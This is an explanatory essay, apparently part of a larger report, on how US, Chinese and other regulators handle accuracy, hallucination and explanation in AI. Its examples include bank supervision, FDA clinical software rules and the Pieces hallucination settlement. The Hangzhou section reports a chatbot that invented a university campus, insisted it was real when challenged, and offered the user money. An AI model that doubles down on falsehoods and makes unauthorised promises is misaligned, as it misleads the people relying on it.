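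Circulars only set out how the CFPB reads the law, and it can withdraw them without replacing them. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the two circulars remain in force.

### Independent challenge behind closed doors

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely. Several features of bank supervision support this argument. Large banks employ people to find fault with models, and examiners can ask to see their work. Under NIST's framework, by contrast, a company can have its own staff review a system and keep the results private. Bank examiners also return regularly, so they can ask whether a bank has fixed the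 problems they found last time.

The approach depends on examiners being willing to challenge banks, and the new guidance gives them less basis for doing so. An examiner who thinks a bank has tested its chatbot too little must connect that weakness to a risk of harm or a breach of law. This requirement is reasonable for a drafting assistant, but it is harder to meet for rare errors, whose harm may not be visible until after they occur.

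Outsiders cannot tell how well this supervision works, because examination reports are confidential and banks generally may not publish them. Supervisors have a good reason for secrecy, since news of a serious weakness could cause customers to withdraw their money, and banks may be more candid in private. But few customers would leave a bank if its chatbot misquoted fees in 2% of its answers. The agencies could publish chatbot error rates for groups of banks without naming any of them, so that outsiders could at least see whether the chatbots are improving.

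Models bought from suppliers are a bigger problem because the bank cannot examine the training data or find out why an answer changed after an update. The April guidance acknowledges that a bank may be unable to validate a supplier's model or get the information it asks for, but says "the principles of model risk management remain applicable" (quoted in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The bank can still test the model's output on its own cases and limit what the model may do.

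The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank supervisors examine certain services that other companies perform for banks. This power could cover a firm that runs a bank's chatbot, but it is less clear how far it extends to the developer of a general-purpose model that the firm pays to use. Even full access to the model would not show an examiner why it refused a particular loan.

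## Clinical software in the United States, its reasons and its advertised error rates

In the United States, giving reasons for its recommendations can help exempt clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. But under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

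No federal rule sets a maximum hallucination rate for software that summarises hospital records. When a Dallas company advertised that its summaries almost never contained serious hallucinations, the Texas attorney general challenged the claim under a general law against deceptive trade practices.

### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The exemption covers software that meets all four of the conditions in the Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

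- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

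A program that reads X-rays fails the first condition, and one that advises patients fails the third. General chatbots usually fall outside the FDA's authority, even when people ask them about medicines, because whether a product is a device depends on what its maker intends it for.

The fourth condition also depends on intention. The maker has to make review possible, but nobody has to show that doctors carry it out. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and considers it worse when a decision is urgent, so a sepsis alarm cannot meet the condition. For other decisions, it expects a doctor with enough time and information to use her own judgement. The X-ray experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt this, because explanations barely helped clinicians resist a biased model.

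The software or its labelling should state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It should describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. These are recommendations, and a developer may meet the condition in another way.

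One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose and overall performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because a doctor cannot tell what information it takes from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another example is software that ranks treatments for depression. The FDA would also treat it as a device, because it does not provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify which studies are closest to the patient's case.

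Both developers could avoid FDA review by disclosing more, without making any of their software's recommendations more accurate. The disclosed test results might discourage doctors from using a poor product, but the FDA sets no minimum for those results.

### The 2026 revision

The FDA interpreted the conditions more strictly in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused it of adding requirements not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued looser guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

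The main change concerns software that gives a single answer, as chatbots often do. The FDA still regards a specific diagnosis or instruction as a directive, which fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules. For example, a program may recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment. The same policy applies to software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

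National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) finds no explanation of how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate. Developers also have less security under the FDA's enforcement policy than under the statutory exemption, because the agency can change the policy without Congress.

### How a language model fares

A hospital might use a language model to summarise the stay of a patient with kidney disease. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third condition. If every sentence in the summary links to an entry in the patient's record, the doctor can check it, and the software has a good chance of qualifying.

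FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisory committee, notes that a tool meant to summarise a consultation may hallucinate a diagnosis that never came up in it. This makes the limits of the product's intended use hard to determine. If the tool adds "probable heart failure" to a summary when nobody had diagnosed it, the doctor is given a diagnosis by software that its maker did not intend to diagnose anyone. The paper does not settle how often this could happen before a summary tool became a diagnostic one.

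A suggestion is harder to exempt from regulation than a summary. If the model recommends a drug and cites a clinical guideline, the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the drug. This check works even if the model arrived at the recommendation in some other way, because the doctor needs to know whether the drug suits the patient. But a rejected job applicant wants to contest a decision that someone else has already made, so she needs to know what actually caused it.

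But a doctor who checks the guideline will not learn what the model overlooked. If the model ignored an allergy recorded three years ago, the guideline will still appear to support the drug. The mammogram example suggests that the doctor should also learn which variables influenced the output, but the model's own account may not match the variables it actually used.

The model's general knowledge is another obstacle. In one of the FDA's examples, software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis remains a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". A language model's developer cannot say which parts of the training text produced a particular suggestion. The hospital's supplier could instruct the model to use only retrieved guidelines, but would need to test whether it does. Suppliers will find little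 help with this in the guidance, which mentions AI techniques only once, in a list of possible methods.

### What the FDA has done about generative devices

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. A handful of generative tools had received "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with the agency during development but is not an authorisation. Two of them interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

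FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and proposes to rate each function by how far it directs or replaces a clinician and by how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be.

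The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device on real patients' data without letting it affect their care. After sale, clinicians could review samples of its output. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade for other devices.

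This approach relies on performance rather than explanation. A supplier whose model nobody can explain might get FDA authorisation if the model does well in tests, while a supplier who explains a recommendation well can avoid FDA review, even though its product could easily be the less accurate of the two.

Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how developers should set the criteria a device has to meet, and does not specify sample sizes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also does not identify which generative functions count as devices. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", and many companies avoid the question by selling administrative tools.

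Companies that build on someone else's model may know little about it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A device maker could then cite that file in its application, with the developer's permission. Bank examiners also lack information about suppliers' models, and this idea might work for them too.

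The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for a device's safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is hard to reconcile with the Cures Act exemption, which relies on doctors to evaluate each recommendation. Formal guidance could take months or years, according to Covington.

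### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies sells software that writes summaries and drafts notes in hospitals' electronic records. The company had announced that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for hospital patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software.

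The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. At that rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations.

The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have violated the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It did not offer a rate of its own. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces did not have to pay one. Instead, it signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", and the state gave up its claims over the advertised figures. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that the two sides filed the assurance in court in late August 2024. Attorney General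 Ken Paxton announced the agreement on 18 September.

When Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculates the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. It must not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses, including misuse that could make the output less accurate or, in the words quoted by HIPAA Journal, "increase the risk of harm to individuals". The agreement runs for five years, but the attorney general can rescind it after one year if the company asks.

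Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which according to Pieces did not mention the safety of its products. No court decided whether the rate was accurate.

### What it takes to prove 1 in 100,000

If reviewers compare *n* randomly chosen summaries with the patients' records and find no severe error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of severe errors is about 3/*n*. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%, assuming errors occur independently. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the company would have to have about 300,000 summaries checked, with no severe error found.

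The furniture shop needed 600 correct answers by the same formula, because its limit was 1 in 200. The 300,000 summaries Pieces would need are under 6% of those it had generated, so it would have enough to review, but paying the reviewers might be a problem. At five minutes per summary, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one full-time employee.

One severe error raises the number of summaries that must be reviewed to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. Even a product with half the advertised error rate, or one severe error in 200,000 summaries, has only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Its maker should therefore plan a larger review from the start. The maker also has to restart the review after a major change to the model.

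Reviewers miss errors too, especially after reading hundreds of accurate summaries. If they catch only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports a limit of 1 in 50,000, and the company needs 600,000 summaries to support its claim. It can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones. If they find 80 of 100 planted errors, the company needs about 375,000 summaries, or somewhat more because 80% is itself an estimate.

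The definition of "severe" can change the result far more. Pieces developed its own metrics, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). The invented figures below show how much the rates could differ for one million summaries from the same software.

| What the company counts as severe | Summaries affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim the record does not support | 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| A false claim that could change treatment | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
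| A false claim that could cause death or lasting injury | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, but only if no clinician corrected it before it entered the record | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

Only the last definition supports the advertised claim, and the resulting rate depends on the vigilance of hospital staff as well as the quality of the software. A company could also count sentences instead of summaries. If each summary has 30 sentences, the rate in the third row becomes 1 in 300,000, which also supports the claim. The duty to disclose definitions is therefore important. A hospital that learns that "severe" excludes errors its own doctors corrected can work out that those doctors have to keep checking.

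### Hallucinations in clinical notes

Published research gives some idea of how common these errors are. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. The clinicians compared each sentence with the transcript and classified an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

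Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The clinicians classified 84 of these as major, or 0.65% of all sentences. If no note contained more than one major hallucination, 19% of notes contained one.

The clinicians also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly left out of the notes. Of these omissions, 286 were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A missing allergy can be as dangerous as an invented one, but an advertised hallucination rate would not include omissions.

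These numbers do not show that Pieces' claim was false. The study covered consultation notes rather than hospital records, combined 18 experimental set-ups, some much better than others, and used models that are now old. The team, which included employees of a company that makes such software, reduced major errors considerably by changing the instructions and the workflow. But the gap between major errors in up to a fifth of notes and severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries is very large. A hospital offered the second figure should ask what counts as severe and how many reviews the figure is based on.

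### What policing claims can achieve

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has brought similar cases. A week after the Texas announcement, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the FTC challenged Workado's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

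The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. A company that advertises an error rate of 1 in 100,000 after reviewing 5,000 summaries does not meet this standard, even if the figure is right, because 5,000 summaries without an error would only support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,700. The FTC can ask for the review records and does not have to measure the rate itself.

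Disproving an exaggerated claim can also take much less work than proving a true one. If severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding one in a random sample of 1,000 is below 1%, so an investigator who found one would have good reason to doubt the claim. A hospital could run the same check before buying the software.

These cases can therefore stop companies from inventing impressive numbers, and the Texas agreement gives hospitals a definition they can question. But they do much less to reduce errors. Pieces could comply with the agreement by disclosing a severe hallucination rate of 1 in 500, without improving its product. A hospital might then choose a competitor that advertises no rate, even if that competitor makes more mistakes.

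If regulators police only the error rates that companies choose to advertise, companies have a reason to call their software "highly accurate" and leave out the number. The EU AI Act avoids this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to give deployers an accuracy figure whether or not they advertise one. American hospitals can require something similar through their contracts. A hospital could ask every supplier for its rates of major hallucinations and omissions per summary, how it defines them, and how many summaries were reviewed. The hospital could then repeat part of the review on its own patients' records.

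## Rules that demand truthful output directly, in China and in US federal purchasing

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that everything a generative AI service produces must be "true and accurate". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully. Both rules concern the output itself. The EU AI Act, in contrast, ties its accuracy duty to high-risk uses, and NIST describes a process for managing risk. But China weakened the wording before its rule took effect, and US agencies judge a model's truthfulness mainly from documents its vendor supplies.

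### China's draft and final measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China released the draft on 11 April 2023, and the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' English translation of the draft (*Translation*, 2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | Draft | Final version |
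|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| After a violation | Filter the content and prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining the model | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
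| Penalties where no other law sets them | Warnings, suspension and fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |

Read literally, the draft set a rule that no company could have followed while offering a general chatbot. Any factual error, such as a wrong birthday, would have been a violation. The draft had no exception for fiction, so a chatbot would also have broken the rule by inventing the plot of a novel.

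The final measures do not explain the change. The public could comment on the draft until 10 May, and companies and legal experts gave their views, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Other revisions suggest that the government wanted to protect a young industry. The final version gives development and security equal weight and exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, joined the internet regulator in issuing it.

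### Stricter rules for prohibited content

Besides the duty to improve accuracy, providers face much stricter content controls. They must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system or material that harms the nation's image. The draft prohibited all "false information", while the final version prohibits "fake and harmful information". A harmless mistake, such as a wrong birthday, should therefore no longer count, though the authorities decide which falsehoods are harmful.

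According to Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, the difference is between results and conduct. A provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates prohibited content, but it only has to take reasonable care to make its output accurate.

Chatbots that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the government. Inspectors can also require a provider to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

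China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Reviewers check a sample of 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

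Only two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful content, and both relate to sensitive services such as medical information. Most of the others concern prohibited content, discrimination, unfair business practices and other people's rights. A general chatbot could pass these tests and still invent facts, such as the nonexistent university campus at issue in China's first court case about liability for hallucination.

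### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. It described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After Liang gave it details from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, asking for 9,999 yuan.

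The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that he could not enforce the chatbot's promise because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make such an offer.

The court also classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026), in the *People's Court Daily*, give four reasons: a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which anyone could practically check its quality; the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous; the provider cannot foresee or control each answer well enough; and liability without fault could hold back the industry. By contrast, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

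The company convinced the court that it had been careful enough. It had warned users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the chat interface that answers could be inaccurate. It had used retrieval and other common techniques to make answers more reliable, and had completed the required government filings and assessments. Song and Wang (2026) report in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* that the court expects a general chatbot to be as reliable as the market average, and expects more from services in fields such as health care and psychological counselling.

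This standard becomes stricter as the industry improves, but it gives a company little reason to do better than its competitors. The government filings are also weak evidence of accuracy because the tests behind them mostly concern other kinds of content. The court looked at the company's general precautions, even though the chatbot had repeated its false claim after a user challenged it. A stricter court might have asked why a system with retrieval did not check the university's website at that point.

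Liang would probably have lost under a stricter standard too. He said he had missed the chance to apply because of the false answer, but he offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decision. Song and Wang note that the ruling does not settle what a provider must do when a hallucination causes real harm, especially to children or other vulnerable people.

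### Truthfulness as a condition of US government contracts

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

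The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty seems to address the guessing that Kalai and colleagues blame for many hallucinations. Read literally, however, it covers gaps in the available information, not gaps in the model's knowledge. The available information about Adam Kalai's birthday is neither incomplete nor contradictory, so a model that guesses the date breaks the general duty to be truthful but arguably not the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. A clearer rule would require the model to admit when it does not know something, even if the information is available.

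The administration says it is hesitant to regulate models that companies sell to the public, so the order does not apply to them. Contracts must require the vendor to comply with both principles. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which numbered this guidance M-26-04. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

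- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask the vendor for more information if it thinks the planned use requires it. It can ask what the vendor did in training to make answers factual, and how the vendor instructed the model to respond when information is incomplete. It can also ask for accuracy or honesty scores on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". M-26-04 does not name a test or set a maximum error rate.

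Contracts should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single false answer is therefore not enough to end a contract. Agencies must add these terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

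In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves. M-26-04 does not require independent tests, and vendors can fill their model cards with generic statements. Hickok also worries that complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. This criticism is slightly too broad, because agencies must also give their own staff a way to report violations. But a member of the public who gets a false answer from an agency's chatbot may be able to complain only to the vendor.

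Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. This is true of a model that only predicts text, but letting a model look up sources or decline to answer can prevent some false answers.

### From guidance to contract clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has since written a standard clause for AI purchases. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft, including the two principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some of the changes industry groups had asked for and set 19 October 2026 as the start date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It did so ahead of formal rulemaking. Some commenters were relieved by the final text but still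 worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The Pentagon sent its acquisition officials guidance on the same principles in October, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

No agency appears to have ended a contract because a model gave false answers. In the hardest test so far, Hickok's organisation and other civil society groups told the Office of Management and Budget that xAI's Grok violated the order, citing output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Hickok wrote in March that the administration was nevertheless expanding its use of Grok.

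### A plain question and a contested one

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether a university has a campus in a particular city. The chatbot wrongly says yes, although the university's website has the correct answer.

Under China's final measures, the false answer is not in itself a violation, but the provider has to show that it warned users and took the usual steps to make its answers accurate, as Liang's opponent did. Under the draft, the provider would have broken the rule and would have had three months to prevent a repeat.

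The US rule would apply if the student were using, for example, a federal agency's student loan chatbot. The answer would plainly conflict with the duty to be truthful, but the vendor could correct it and keep the contract, even if the chatbot made up a different campus the next day. The student could not rely on the order in court, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights. So although the American text is much stricter than the Chinese one, a vendor that responds to complaints is fairly safe under both.

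The two rules diverge more if the student asks whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak in Wuhan. This question has a true answer, but the public evidence does not establish it. An expert group at the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a leak without data that China had not shared. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a leak as the true origin, and the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have emerged in the United States.

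A Chinese provider that takes its accuracy duty seriously would have its chatbot describe the evidence and the disagreement. But officials might decide that this answer harms the nation's image, and reasonable care is no defence when a chatbot generates prohibited content. The provider would be safer if its chatbot refused to answer or repeated the government's position, and the measures do not require the chatbot to mention any uncertainty.

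The American rule requires the better answer, because the available information is incomplete and contradictory. A chatbot that simply answered "yes" would violate the order, even though that answer matches the White House's position. However, the officials who judge compliance work for the president, and a vendor may not want to risk testing whether they would apply the order this way.

Agencies could reduce this problem by testing the two kinds of question separately. Suppose model A answers 98 of 100 plain questions correctly but admits uncertainty on only 40 of 100 contested ones, while model B scores 90 and 95. M-26-04 mentions both kinds of question but does not indicate which model would count as more truthful. The loan office would probably want A, and an agency that studies the origins of epidemics would want B. If agencies published these scores with the questions, outsiders could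 also see what the government had classified as contested.

### Whether a duty of truth lets the state define truth

One objection to these rules is that a government that can punish falsehood must decide what is false, and will be tempted to treat criticism of itself as false. China's content controls largely confirm this. But the government could suppress an answer about Wuhan without the accuracy clause, so the clause is not the main cause of this censorship.

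The American order also gives critics some support. It describes DEI as a threat to reliable AI and defines DEI to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both concepts with data and disagree about the results. A model that accurately summarised this research might therefore satisfy the truth-seeking principle but be suspect under the neutrality principle. M-26-04 omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle, but it cannot change the order.

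Defenders can point out that the government is only choosing what to buy, that it has to avoid being too prescriptive, and that vendors can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give their models. This defence is reasonable as long as vendors can cheaply offer the government a separate version. If they train one model for everyone, the government's preferences will also affect the answers the public gets.

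The objection is much weaker for plain questions, because a government can establish that a campus does not exist without any special authority to decide what is true. The danger is that officials will treat a contested question as plain, as both governments have come close to doing with the origin of COVID-19.

### The case for a legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that model makers should have such a duty. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", meaning confident output that is subtly wrong, oversimplified or biased, from systems not designed primarily to be truthful. They compare the effect to environmental damage. One slightly misleading answer about history does no measurable harm, but millions of them could degrade what a society knows.

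If they are right, cases like Liang's cannot solve the problem, because a claimant has to prove a loss. Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for an existing duty to tell the truth and found only limited duties that apply to particular sectors and professions.

Wachter and colleagues think the most promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, it suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013. The suggestions were partly based on what other people had searched for, but the court held that users still expect them to have some connection with the person. Wachter and colleagues think users expect the same of a chatbot's answers.

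The ruling would not support a general duty of truth, as they acknowledge. Google had to act only after someone told it about a violation, and the case concerned damage to a man's reputation. They therefore propose a new duty for the makers of both general and specialised models, with several safeguards:

- No single public or private body may be the sole judge of truth.
- Models should draw on diverse and representative sources, and not simply repeat the most common claim.
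- Companies must report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models with the truth.
- On contentious topics, they must consult local people, and the public must have a part in the resulting changes to the model.

These safeguards partly answer the objection about state power. Critics of regulation can also overlook that, without regulation, a few companies decide how chatbots treat disputed subjects and tell the public little about it. A duty to disclose those decisions would be useful even to someone who distrusts the government.

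But a regulator enforcing the proposal would have to make difficult choices about which sources are diverse enough and whom a company must consult. Diversity can also make an answer worse. A student who asks where a campus is needs the correct address, not a range of views, and a chatbot that gave equal space to every theory about vaccines would mislead people. Wachter and colleagues also want models to follow reliable evidence, but they do not explain how a company should weigh evidence against representativeness when the two conflict. In the United States, a general duty would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech.

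Despite its name, the duty would require companies to take steps towards truth, not to make every answer true. In form, it therefore resembles China's final measures more than the draft. The main difference is that outsiders could examine those steps and help shape them. The duty's requirements are too general for a company to know when it has done enough. A regulator could make them more precise by checking answers to settled questions against public records and, for contested questions, checking only whether the answer discloses the disagreement and cites sources for the main positions. An independent body would have to sort the questions into these two groups and publish the list, so that people could object if a disputed claim were listed as settled.
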